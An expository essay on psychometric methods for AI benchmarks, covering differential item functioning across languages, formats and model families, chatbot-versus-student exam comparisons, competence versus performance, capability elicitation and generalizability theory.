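Translation is meant to change a question's wording without changing the task. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) treated languages as groups and tested whether items became harder or easier relative to English. They ran 102 models on the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven languages. All the models were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

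The researchers estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language with the 1PL model, used anchor items to put the languages on one scale, and tested the remaining items for a shift in difficulty. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed DIF against English. The average shift, including items without significant DIF, was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Across both benchmarks, that amounts to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of solving an item for a model that starts at 50%.

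The MMLU average hides one very different language:

| Language | Tested MMLU items with DIF | Average shift in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Without Swahili, the average falls from 31.8% to 24.3%. On MGSM, the rates ran from 34% to 63%, with Swahili and Telugu highest.

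Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability belongs to particular items rather than to a language as a whole, so retranslating or removing those items could fix it. But the test can't rule out a shift across a whole language, because the anchors absorb any shift that affects all items equally. The study does show that many items shifted by different amounts, including most of the items in Swahili.

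### Do stable anchors inflate the count?

Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages (63 of the 250 MGSM items) and tested only the rest for DIF. The 48.3% is therefore a share of the 187 tested items. If none of the anchors had DIF, the share of the whole test would be 0.483 × 187 / 250, or about 36%. The same adjustment lowers the MMLU figure from 31.8% to about 24%. Some anchors may well have DIF, so the true shares probably lie between these figures and the published ones, provided that the anchors link the languages correctly.

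That condition is less certain, because an item can keep its rank while its difficulty changes. An item that nearly every model solves stays at the easy end of the ranking in any language, even if its difficulty moves by a full logit. Very easy and very hard items are therefore likely to become anchors, although their difficulty is the hardest to estimate. An error in the link would move all the tested items in the same direction and could push many of them over the threshold. The risk is greater on MMLU, where the researchers linked each of six subject areas separately, using about 17 anchors per area on average. Repeating the analysis with anchors of medium difficulty would show how much the count depends on the choice of anchors.

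Dhar and colleagues describe science questions as the most stable under translation because their difficulty ranks agreed best across languages. But STEM had the highest DIF rate of MMLU's six areas, 45.1%, against 23.5% in the humanities. The difference between rank and difficulty may explain this. If difficulties are widely spread, items can shift by a logit or more without changing rank. STEM items may also have been closer to a 50% success rate, where the same shift is easier to detect.

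Related models probably affect the count more than the anchors do. By the rough formula given earlier, a shift estimated from 102 independent models would have a standard error of about 0.28 logits, so a shift of 0.55 would be significant on its own. But many of the 102 are probably fine-tuned from the same few base models. If they provide only as much information as 20 independent models, the standard error rises to 0.63 and the threshold for significance to about 1.2 logits, which is more than the average shift on MGSM. However, every model was tested on every language version, and an analysis that used this pairing could be more sensitive.

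Discrimination, which measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, may be a bigger problem than difficulty. On MGSM, the correlation of items' discriminations between two languages averaged only 0.10. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because the correlation was 0.61 when Dhar and colleagues split the models randomly into two halves and compared their estimates within one language. Having relatives of the same base model in both halves could have raised that figure, but the gap is still large. It suggests that metric invariance fails between languages, so one unit of estimated ability need not mean the same thing in German and in Thai. Dhar and colleagues did not test individual items for DIF in discrimination because they could not find anchor items with stable discrimination.

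Total scores were much more stable across languages than item difficulties were. The researchers selected half of the MGSM items by their estimated difficulty in one language, then used those items in a second language to rank models left out of the selection. This ranking correlated at 0.95 with the ranking on the full test in that second language. On MMLU, the correlation was 0.88. Shifts in item difficulty in opposite directions partly cancel in a total score, and models in such a large pool differ enough in ability that the remaining shifts have little effect on their ranking.

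### Chatbots and students

Zeinfeld and colleagues compared chatbots with people on two multiple-choice exams. One was a 22-item high-school chemistry test taken by 931 students. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. The chatbots included an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 and 4.5 Sonnet. Each model received the whole exam as a PDF 20 times and returned a list of final answers.

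The researchers matched chatbots and students on the number of other items they had solved, then applied both Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 items on the chemistry test and 29 on the entrance exam, while logistic regression flagged 10 on each. Mantel-Haenszel also flagged all 20 of the logistic regression items, but the two methods gave opposite labels for which group had the advantage on each one. The table shows six of the chemistry items.

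| Item | Students right | Chatbots right | Mantel-Haenszel label for chatbots | Logistic regression label for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Advantage | Disadvantage |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Advantage | Disadvantage |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Advantage | Disadvantage |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Disadvantage | Advantage |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Disadvantage | Advantage |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Disadvantage | Advantage |

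The raw percentages agree with logistic regression on all 10 of its chemistry items and contradict Mantel-Haenszel on all 17 of its items. Matching on ability can reverse a raw difference, as Zeinfeld and colleagues say it did for items 6 and 7. But the two groups had similar averages on this test, 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, so matching should change little, and a reversal on all 17 items would be highly unusual.

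A swapped sign is a much simpler explanation. Under the usual convention, set out in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), an odds ratio above 1 means that the item favours the reference group. Zeinfeld and colleagues state the same rule, with students as the reference group. Someone may have swapped the groups when entering them into the software. If so, the two methods agree on which group each of the 20 shared items favours and differ only in how many items they flag.

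The apparent disagreement led the researchers to run a placebo test. They replaced the chatbots with random students in 50 datasets per exam, so any item flagged for DIF would be a false alarm. Logistic regression flagged no entrance-exam items in any of the 50 runs. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many items once or twice and a few up to five times, which the researchers took as a sign that it is too noisy to use alone. But a test at the 5% level should flag an item without DIF in two or three of 50 runs. By chance, about four of the 40 entrance-exam items would be flagged five or more times, and only two were. Logistic regression produced fewer false alarms largely because the researchers also required a minimum improvement in fit, which is a stricter filter than the minimum odds ratio they set for Mantel-Haenszel.

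The placebo test also doesn't reproduce the design's main weakness, which is treating repeated runs as separate test-takers. The students who stood in for chatbots were all different people, while the real chatbot group consisted of repeated runs of only six models. A placebo group of six students, each copied 20 times with small changes, would have matched the real data better.

Two chemistry experts examined the items that logistic regression had flagged. Items 6 and 7 required reading diagrams, and chatbots did worse on them than students with equal scores on the rest of the test. One diagram showed dissolved particles but left out the water molecules around them, a convention that students know from class. Chatbots did better than matched students on items such as 17, where the mistake to avoid was considering only the mass of a piece of metal and ignoring the rest of the system.

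The experts knew which group each item favoured before they explained why, and they did not examine items without DIF. Chatbots may have had no trouble with other diagram items on the test. The explanation fits the evidence that models often misread pictures, but two items are too few to establish it.

The answer format is a plausible cause of the chatbots' disadvantage on items 14 and 15, the other two items where the experts explained such a disadvantage. Both required calculations about gases, and item 14 took several steps. The experts blamed subtle wording and errors carried from one step to the next. But the prompt asked for a list of final answers, and models can lose many points on multi-step problems when they don't write out their working. A prompt that asked for the working might have removed much of the DIF on these items.

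### Model families and near ties

DIF can also affect comparisons between AI models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined whether a model's leaderboard rank depends on items that favour its family. Their groups were five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). Their data, from the RouterEval collection, covered five benchmarks with 1,823 to 5,000 models on each. Most of these models could be used only to estimate item parameters.

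They split the models into two halves by owner, the person or organisation that published them. In one half, they estimated each model's abilities along 8 to 128 dimensions without using the family labels, so that a family's general strength in mathematics, for example, would not appear as DIF on every mathematics item. They then measured how much families still differed on each item and kept the half of the items with the smallest differences, while preserving the full benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty. Finally, they scored models from the other half on these low-DIF items.

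The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau with the original rankings was between 0.90 and 0.95, where 1 means an identical order, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. Pairs that started within one percentage point of each other changed places far more often. The table shows how many of these pairs changed places, and how many did so on random sets of items with the same length and mixture.

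| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the two orders were unrelated, half of the pairs would reverse, so a lead of less than a point on MMLU-Pro gave almost no indication of which model would lead on the low-DIF items. The exception is WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Scoring the models on a random half of its items reversed a third of the near ties, and removing items with DIF had no further effect.

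The random sets are an essential control because shortening any test reverses some close comparisons. Family differences don't account for all of the extra reversals. On the four affected benchmarks, near-tied models of the same family also changed places about 10 points more often on the low-DIF items than on random ones. Other differences between the two sets of items may therefore explain between a third and three fifths of the extra reversals between families. Estimating the abilities by a more direct method also reduced the effect, from 17–29 extra points to 8–23, though it remained significant on the same four benchmarks.

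No family gained consistently from the low-DIF items. Zheng and Yang also had two language models compare 250 high-DIF items with 250 similar items, without telling the models which were which, and found no type of content that reliably distinguished the two sets. They do not claim that the low-DIF ranking is better. An item may favour Qwen models because of incidental wording or because those models know more about the subject, and removing it would be a mistake in the second case.

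DIF estimates for single items were only moderately repeatable, even with so many models. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF among models from one half of the owners, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth among models from the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. Some of this agreement may be because both halves included models that different owners had fine-tuned from the same weights. If a study of encodings used 20 models, its list of the items with the most DIF would probably change a great deal if the study were repeated with 20 others.

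### When one score covers several abilities

An item can appear to have DIF because the matching score combines several abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a clear example in HarmBench, a set of requests that models should refuse. They used results for 81 models on 398 items and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. HarmBench measures a tendency rather than a capability, but false signs of DIF can arise the same way on any test.

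When the researchers matched models on their total scores, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items. HarmBench contains direct requests, requests placed inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. When the researchers matched models separately on each kind of request, only one item was still flagged. They also predicted held-out answers more accurately when they allowed for three tendencies instead of one. Refusing to help with a crime is evidently different from failing to reproduce a song, partly because a model can only reproduce a text that it has memorised. Two models with equal totals could therefore differ in both.

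But separate matching can also hide a real difference. If one developer had trained its models to be especially strict about copyright, matching on the copyright score would remove that difference along with the DIF. So Stewart and colleagues don't claim that the developers' models behave alike. They also found no DIF between closed and open models, although the average scores were 0.776 and 0.507, which looks like impact without DIF. But with so few models, the tests could have missed moderate DIF in either comparison.

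For the grid puzzles, an analyst who finds DIF between the JSON and picture versions should check whether the flagged items require a common skill, such as counting. If they do, matching separately on counting puzzles would show whether the DIF is limited to individual items or pictures make counting harder in general.

### How to test text against pictures

*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* is the closest existing study to a DIF test between text and pictures. It tested 24 models on each item in four conditions: text and image, text only, image only, and neither. The image held different information from the text, so removing it removed part of the question. The comparison therefore shows which inputs a question requires. Testing the effect of format would require presenting the same information as text and as a picture.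 The study's equations also assume that every added input raises ability and lowers difficulty, which would be wrong for pictures that make a task harder.

The SEAM benchmark of Tang and colleagues has a more suitable design because 21 models answered its 3,200 questions both in text notation and as images. An analyst who had each model's answer to each question could estimate an item's change in difficulty by dividing the number of models that solved it only as text by the number that solved it only as an image. Comparing this with the average change for the same task would show whether the item has DIF beyond the general effect of using images.

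With 21 models, this would rarely work for single items. Suppose 8 models solve an item only as text and 2 only as an image. The ratio is 4, or 1.4 logits, a very large effect, but an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.11. The simplest correction for 3,200 tests divides the 5% threshold by 3,200. To pass it, at least 17 of the 21 models would have to solve the item only in the same version, and none could solve it only in the other.

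Testing groups of items is more realistic. Before looking at the results, the analyst could mark every molecule whose text notation tokenizers split badly and every graph whose drawing has crossing lines. A mixed model would then estimate whether these features change the gap between text and image scores, using hundreds of items for each estimate. It would need terms for differences between AI models and between model families, and a floor for guessing. The music items would contribute little because the AI models scored not far above chance on sheet music, and answers that are mostly guesses don't show which images are harder.

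To study single items, researchers would need to run more models on the same questions. The earlier calculation suggests that about 80 independent models would be enough to detect an effect that ETS classes as large on an item of medium difficulty, without correcting for multiple tests. Many of these could be open models that accept images. The results would then describe mainly small and medium-sized models, so the leading commercial models would need a separate test with harder items and several runs per model.

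## Is a gap between formats an error of the test or a limit of the model?

A study with enough models could find the puzzles that show DIF between text and pictures, but Stewart and colleagues point out that such a test would not establish the cause. If a model solves 80% of the grid puzzles in JSON and 55% as pictures, an evaluator might treat the 25-point gap as measurement error and correct for it. A sceptic might reply that the model has no general ability to find rules, only a narrower one that works on rows of integers. Both could be wrong if solving the picture versions requires a separate ability, such as telling colours and edges apart, in which models really differ.

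### An error that averages out

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, treat the effect of phrasing as an error that an evaluator can estimate and remove. They describe a model's score on question i as a sum:

score = t_i + s(x_i) + ε_i

Here t_i is the model's true accuracy on the question, s(x_i) is the shift caused by one particular phrasing, and ε_i is random error. With only one phrasing per question, nobody can separate t from s. A score of 70% fits a true accuracy of 70% with no shift just as well as a true accuracy of 60% with a shift of 10 points. More questions don't help if their author phrases them all similarly. Jo and Wilson therefore assume that the shifts average zero over all natural phrasings of a question, so that the average score over many phrasings estimates the true accuracy.

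They tested seven small open models on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and LMEntry, a set of elementary language exercises. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the published wording differed systematically from the average over many phrasings, by up to 15 percentage points. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about three such results. Faulty rewordings probably didn't cause the differences, because they would mostly have lowered scores on the new phrasings, and the differences went in both directions. On a rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the published wording than on average, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. They also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on two tasks and found differences of at most 8 points.

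To calculate a margin of error, Jo and Wilson average each question over its phrasings, then repeatedly draw whole questions at random and recalculate the overall score. Drawing single answers would make the margin too narrow, since twenty phrasings of one question carry less information than twenty questions. They also propose an adaptive test based on the 2PL model. A program picks the question most informative at the current estimate of the AI's ability, gives it to the AI in several phrasings, updates the estimate and repeats. The test reached a similar standard error with 4% to 27% of the questions, but an evaluator has to know each question's difficulty and discrimination beforehand.

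Jo and Wilson advise evaluators to also report sensitivity, the average distance between a model's score on one phrasing of a question and its mean score over all phrasings. Sensitivity ranged from 10 to 50 points for the small models. If a model gets a share p of the phrasings right, the measure equals 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50 points. These figures are less alarming than they look, because a model with a 70% chance of success on every phrasing would reach about 42 points through luck alone.

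Whether the shifts average zero is a matter of definition and depends on which versions count. The choice of versions has little effect for ordinary rewordings but a large one for pictures. The model that scores 80% in JSON and 55% on pictures averages 67.5% if half the versions are pictures and 77.5% if a tenth are. The data can't show which mixture is natural. Jo and Wilson leave open whether a benchmark measures the intended construct, so their method suits changes that clearly have nothing to do with the construct, such as a new separator or a different order of options. Before applying it to pictures, an evaluator must decide that reading them is not part of the ability.

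An average over several versions of a test can also describe none of them well. In Dhar and colleagues' comparison of languages, the items with significant DIF shifted by about 38 percentage points for a model with a 50% chance of success. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because items whose shift happens to look large are more likely to reach significance. Still, a score averaged over two languages would be a poor guide to performance on such an item in either language.

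### Knowing how and managing to do it

Someone who can read both digits and number words, but can add 17 and 25 only in digits, has learned a procedure for digits and not addition in general. The same argument applies to a model whose reasoning fails in a new notation, as when GPT-5.2 lost 14 points on the original ARC puzzles after symbols such as "!" replaced the digits. Under the definition in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), if fluent speakers do a task by using their knowledge of certain properties of language, their performance depends causally on those properties and does not vary with others. By that standard, a model whose success depends on the choice of symbols is not yet competent at finding rules.

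The term "competence" comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished what speakers know about their language from their performance, meaning how they use it on a given occasion. A tired speaker can lose the thread of a long sentence without forgetting any grammar. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect the same distinction. Either success or failure on a test can mislead us about competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf describe a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. They observe that psychologists apply the distinction to both kinds of case when they study people, while researchers who study language models use it almost only to discount successes.

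The ConceptARC results need both corrections, because o3's score overstated how often it found the intended rule when tasks were given as integers and understated it when they were given as pictures.

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this defence of language models. In a 2023 paper he argued that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, so a failure shows a lack of it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) answers that the distinction between competence and performance applies naturally to language models. The probabilities a model gives to strings of words would be its competence, and its answers to prompts its performance. A model might give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, yet choose wrongly when asked which is correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example.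 A base model, which has had no training in following instructions, may be unable to answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format, but still give the right continuation a higher probability.

Some experimental evidence supports a gap of this kind. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) tested models on grammar and concepts using prompted answers, word probabilities and patterns of activity inside the models. Scores were lowest for prompted answers and highest for internal activity. Training the models to follow instructions improved their prompted answers but hardly changed the internal measure, so the gap shrank. However, researchers usually read such internal patterns with a separate small classifier, which may pick up information that the model never uses.

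Without independent evidence of competence, anyone could use the distinction to excuse any failure. Katzir's position is too strict for a case like Qwen3-VL-8B, which failed most mathematics problems shown as pictures but solved nearly all of them when working from its own transcripts. GPT-5.2's trouble with unfamiliar symbols is a better candidate for a real limit, since nobody has shown that it could solve the same puzzles after translating the symbols back. Poor tokenization might also explain the loss, though.

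### A second ability

Two versions of a question can also need different mixtures of abilities. Suppose the log-odds of solving a puzzle in JSON are reasoning − 1, while as a picture they are the average of reasoning and perception, again minus 1. Three invented models would then get these results:

| Model | Reasoning | Perception | Chance in JSON | Chance as picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
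| B | 2 | 2 | 73% | 73% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 27% | 50% |

The average gap is zero, although A loses 23 points on pictures and C gains 23. An analyst who knew only the JSON results would consider A and B equally able and find that the picture version works differently for them. If the analyst also accounts for perception, the picture version works the same way for all three and no longer shows differential item functioning (DIF).

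Zheng and Yang cite *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) for the point that several abilities can produce apparent DIF. Zhou and colleagues wrote rules for rating a question's demands from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A language model used the rules to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues used the answers of 15 language models to estimate each model's ability on every scale. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on those scales, because its ability on the second scale is below the demand.

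Many benchmarks turned out to require abilities that their designers had not named, or to lack a proper range of difficulty on the ability they had named. If a question draws on several abilities, a new format can easily change how much it depends on each. Zhou and colleagues, however, class the effect of multiple choice as extraneous, arguing that offering options changes the chance of success but not the thinking required. That is debatable, since a model can use partial knowledge to eliminate options.

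Evidence from schools suggests that test designers often intend to measure the extra abilities. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and mathematics items for American pupils aged about 8 to 17. They calculated which words contributed most to the predictions. Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "evidence" were associated with items that favoured girls, and "growth", "rounded" and "hour" with items that favoured boys. Most of the words seemed to mark minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. Girls may write better than boys with the same total score. If so, those boys must do better on the other items, but the analysis flags the writing items because there are fewer of them.

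The finding carries over to formats. If a puzzle set has 90 items about symmetry and 10 about counting, and pictures make counting harder, the counting items will show DIF. Removing them would make the two versions look more alike, but it would also remove counting from the test.

Maeda and Lu's evidence is only suggestive. Their predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared, with the highest figure for girls and boys. Some of the influential words, such as "a" and "for", mean nothing by themselves, and Maeda and Lu warn that deleting a word may not remove the DIF. The item writers had also followed guidelines against bias, so any remaining DIF was more likely to come from the intended topics. Nobody has applied comparable guidelines to most AI benchmarks.

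*Inference on Generalized Latent Variable Models with High-Dimensional Responses and Covariates* (2026) flagged substantially more PISA items when its analysis left out latent abilities altogether, because differences in ability between groups of students then looked like differences in how the items worked. Leaving out just one of several abilities can have the same effect on a smaller scale, as with the total scores on HarmBench.

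Adding abilities doesn't always remove DIF. Zheng and Yang allowed for many abilities and still found item differences between model families, though they acknowledge that their adjustment may have missed some differences in capability. An analyst can remove any DIF by inventing an ability that only the flagged items require, but this only renames the DIF. A second ability is a useful explanation only if researchers can measure it with other tasks and use it to predict which models will do badly on pictures.

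### People on paper and on screen

People's scores change with the format too. When Massachusetts moved a school exam online, pupils who took it on a computer scored 0.25 standard deviations lower in English, which Education Week (2019) reports as 11 months of learning. One year later, the loss in English was about half as large, and the loss in mathematics was about a third as large. The losses probably shrank because pupils and schools got used to the online version, so the first year's gap probably doesn't mean that those pupils were 11 months behind in English.

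In *PISA 2012*, more than 200,000 children in 32 economies took mathematics tests both on paper and on a computer. Shanghai's average was over 50 points lower on the computer, or half a standard deviation. The two tests had different questions, so the medium may not explain the whole drop.

*Making sense of mode effects* (Sweiry, 2025), a review for the English exam regulator Ofqual, describes cases where the medium changed the thinking that a question required. In one, pupils had to add two circles to a grid to make a symmetrical pattern. 64.5% succeeded on paper and 88.1% on a computer, a difference of about 1.4 logits. The researchers attributed this to pupils being able to move the circles around on a computer until the pattern looked right, whereas on paper they had to picture the result first. In another case, pupils' writing skill on paper explained 36% of the variation in their scores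 for writing on screen, and their typing skills, a second ability that had little to do with composing an essay, explained a further 11%.

The best test of these explanations in people is the OECD's *PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study*, which randomly assigned students to paper or computer versions of the same items. The OECD compared three statistical models. The first shifted the difficulty of every item by the same amount on the computer, the second let the shift differ between items, and the third added a second ability that only the computer version required. The table shows how much each step improved the fit, measured by the drop in BIC, a statistic that penalises extra parameters.

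| Subject | From a common shift to item shifts | From item shifts to a second ability |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 15,299 | 3,778 |
| Reading | 9,322 | 1,549 |
| Mathematics | 6,771 | 515 |

Statisticians usually count a drop of 10 as very strong evidence, so the second ability probably existed. But with a sample this large, even tiny effects give large drops. The OECD kept the simpler model with item shifts because adding the second ability left students' estimated scores almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.999). It concluded that both versions measured the same construct.

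That correlation compares two estimates from the same answers. Each student took the test either on paper or on screen, so the trial could not show directly whether the same people would do well on both. AI models can take both versions of a test, and their results look less reassuring. On SEAM's notations and diagrams, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first on text and fourth on images. This may mean that models' scores depend heavily on a second ability that barely mattered for schoolchildren.

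### Is invariance too much to ask?

Few people can read a molecule written in SMILES or see a pattern in a grid of integers, so a rule that anyone who fails in one of these notations lacks the underlying ability would exclude most chemists and puzzle solvers. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet. It adds that people in experiments often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. Sweiry doubts that equal performance on paper and screen is a realistic goal even for school questions that use tools such as an on-screen compass.

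The answer depends partly on which level of invariance fails. An unfamiliar notation that makes every puzzle harder by a similar amount breaks scalar invariance, but it doesn't show that the ability is narrow. A change in which models do well is more serious, because it suggests that the versions measure different things. It seems fair to expect that models which reason better about chess positions in FEN also tend to reason better about positions on a board, but requiring equal accuracy on both would be too strict.

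A chemist who knows the rules of SMILES can slowly redraw a string as a diagram and then reason as usual. If a model has shown that it can convert one version of a problem into the other without errors, it is similarly fair to expect it to solve the problem from either version, converting it first if necessary. A model that still fails has a limit that a skilled person would not have.

### Evidence that could settle it

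Changing one component at a time is the most direct way to find the cause of a gap. In a study that Sweiry reviews, Higgins and colleagues gave 219 pupils a reading test on paper, on a screen with pages, or on a screen with scrolling text. Pupils answered 58.1% of the questions correctly on paper, 56.9% with pages on screen and 52.2% with scrolling. Most of the loss came with scrolling rather than the screen itself, although the difference between paper and scrolling was not statistically significant in a sample of that size.

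For the grid puzzles, a researcher could vary the size of the cells and the number of steps in the rule independently. If larger cells close the gap however many steps the rule has, the models had trouble seeing the picture. If the gap remains with large cells and widens in logits as steps are added, the models are worse at reasoning from pictures. The researcher could also ask each model to name the colour of every cell, and check whether this score predicts how much the model's performance drops on other kinds of picture, such as chess boards. A successful prediction would support a general ability to perceive pictures, but success is far from certain, given that models' gaps on TokenSwap and SEAM were almost uncorrelated.

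When a model's final answer is wrong, evidence about how it reached that answer can help explain the failure. On ConceptARC, o3 stated the intended rule for more than a quarter of the picture puzzles it failed, which is hard to explain if it could not find rules in pictures. Measurements of patterns inside the model could add to this evidence if researchers also change those patterns and check that the answer changes with them.

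The effects of training are harder to interpret. Training closed most of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on pictures, but it used solved problems, as did GLM4-9B's training on four answer formats. Those problems could have taught some reasoning along with the format. A cleaner experiment would train a model only to copy grids from pictures into numbers, without any puzzles, and then test it on the puzzles. If the gap closed, the model must already have been able to do the reasoning.

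The amount of training needed to close the gap also matters. Pupils usually get a few practice questions before a computer exam, and the nearest equivalent for a model is a few solved examples in the prompt. If those examples close the gap, the model was hardly missing an ability, but if closing it takes thousands of training puzzles, the training may have created the ability.

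## What can be claimed about capability from a score in one format?

Experiments on the cause of a gap take time, and customers and regulators often have to judge a model before anyone has run them. How far a score in one format helps depends on what they want to claim. Suppose two invented models attempt the same 1,000 grid puzzles in three formats:

| Model | JSON | Prose | Picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
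| A | 80% | 74% | 55% | 69.7% |
| B | 77% | 75% | 68% | 73.3% |

Model A solves 88% of the puzzles in at least one format and 45% in all three. Its developer publishes only the 80%.

### Four claims about one model

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result for model A |
|---|---|---|
| A can solve such puzzles | Success in some format, beyond guessing | 80% in JSON |
| A solves them reliably | The worst format, or the share solved in every format | 55%, or 45% |
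| A is better than B | Both models' scores in the same sample of formats | Ahead in JSON, behind on average |
| A matches people | The same versions for both, and items that work alike for both | Unsupported |

The published 80% is enough to show that model A can solve most of these puzzles, even if it fails them in other formats. However, the score has to be higher than guessing would produce. On four-option questions, a model that guessed blindly would be right in at least one of three formats 58% of the time, so measures such as REST's Max Modal Coverage can overstate a weak model's ability. A correct answer also doesn't show how the model found it. On ConceptARC, for example, o3 got some answers right by using shortcuts.

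Model A's reliability depends on what users will send it. A company that always sends JSON needs repeated runs in JSON and can ignore the results for pictures. If users may send any format, the 55% matters more, as does the 45%, which is how often the format makes no difference to success.

An average can hide this kind of unreliability even within one format. *New Report* (2026), a summary of the publication AI 800-3 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Two tests with the same average can therefore give a user quite different odds of getting the same result twice.

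To claim that A is better than B, an evaluator needs both models' results in the same formats and has to choose those formats before seeing the scores, because the choice can change which model leads. B leads by 3.7 points on the average of all three formats, but A leads by 77% to 76% when the pictures are left out. SEAM's leaderboard also changed between text and images. A one-point lead may disappear even when only the items change, as the near ties between model families showed. The developer of model A can fairly claim a lead of 3 points on puzzles in JSON, but not a lead in abstract reasoning.

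Now suppose that people solve 80% of the puzzles as pictures. Model A also solves 80% in JSON, but only 55% as pictures. Even equal scores on the same version would be weak evidence of equal capability, because people and models may find different puzzles hard, and these differences can cancel out in the total.

Something similar may happen on real benchmarks. NIST estimated how hard the questions in GPQA Diamond were for 22 leading models and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Models and people may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Human performance needs to be measured as carefully as the model's. Costa recommends that a human baseline define who took part and how expert they were, match the tools and time allowed, and document exclusions.

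### Why a low score can't rule out a dangerous ability

"The model can't do this" is a much stronger claim than "the model can", because it covers every format that anyone might try. Suppose a safety test gives a model 50 questions about planning a cyberattack, all as pictures, and the model fails every one. Its true success rate on such picture questions is probably below 6%, but the result puts no upper bound on its success rate when the same questions are given as text.

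A score in one format can fall far below what a model can do. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Pixtral-12B went from failing most mathematics problems shown as pictures to solving most of them once the picture included an instruction to think step by step, and Qwen3-VL-8B did the same after brief training. If the skill had been dangerous, an evaluator who stopped at the first score would have cleared both models. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try many versions of a request and keep the one that works, so the score that matters for safety is the one from the format in which the model does best.

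Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means trying to draw out an ability with different prompts, tools and sometimes training. The best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, includes elicitation experiments in its guidance on automated evaluations. Failed attempts can't prove that an ability is absent, however many there are, but they can support a narrower claim that others can check, such as that none of twenty formats brought out the ability, even with tools and a day of fine-tuning. If a model has open weights, the test should include brief fine-tuning, since any user can do it.

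### Why more items don't fix a single prompt

A score also needs a margin of error, and the usual calculation covers only the choice of items. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among all the things an evaluator could have chosen differently. For one model, with N items, V prompts and R runs of each combination, the variance of the average score is:

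Var(score) = σ²_item / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_item×prompt / (N × V) + σ²_run / (N × V × R)

Here σ²_item is the variance in difficulty between items, and σ²_prompt is the variance between prompts in their average effect. σ²_item×prompt is the variance that arises because some prompts help on some items and hurt on others, much like DIF, and σ²_run is the variance between repeated runs of the same question. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

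Adding items shrinks every term except σ²_prompt / V, because a prompt that suits a model badly suits it just as badly on the added items.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated these terms for MMLU. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1) answered 200 questions in five wordings, at three temperatures (settings for the randomness of a model's output), eight times each. Differences between questions accounted for 43% of the variance, and differences in which questions each model could answer accounted for another 21%. The average effect of wording accounted for only 0.5%, and differences in its effect between models accounted for 1.5%.

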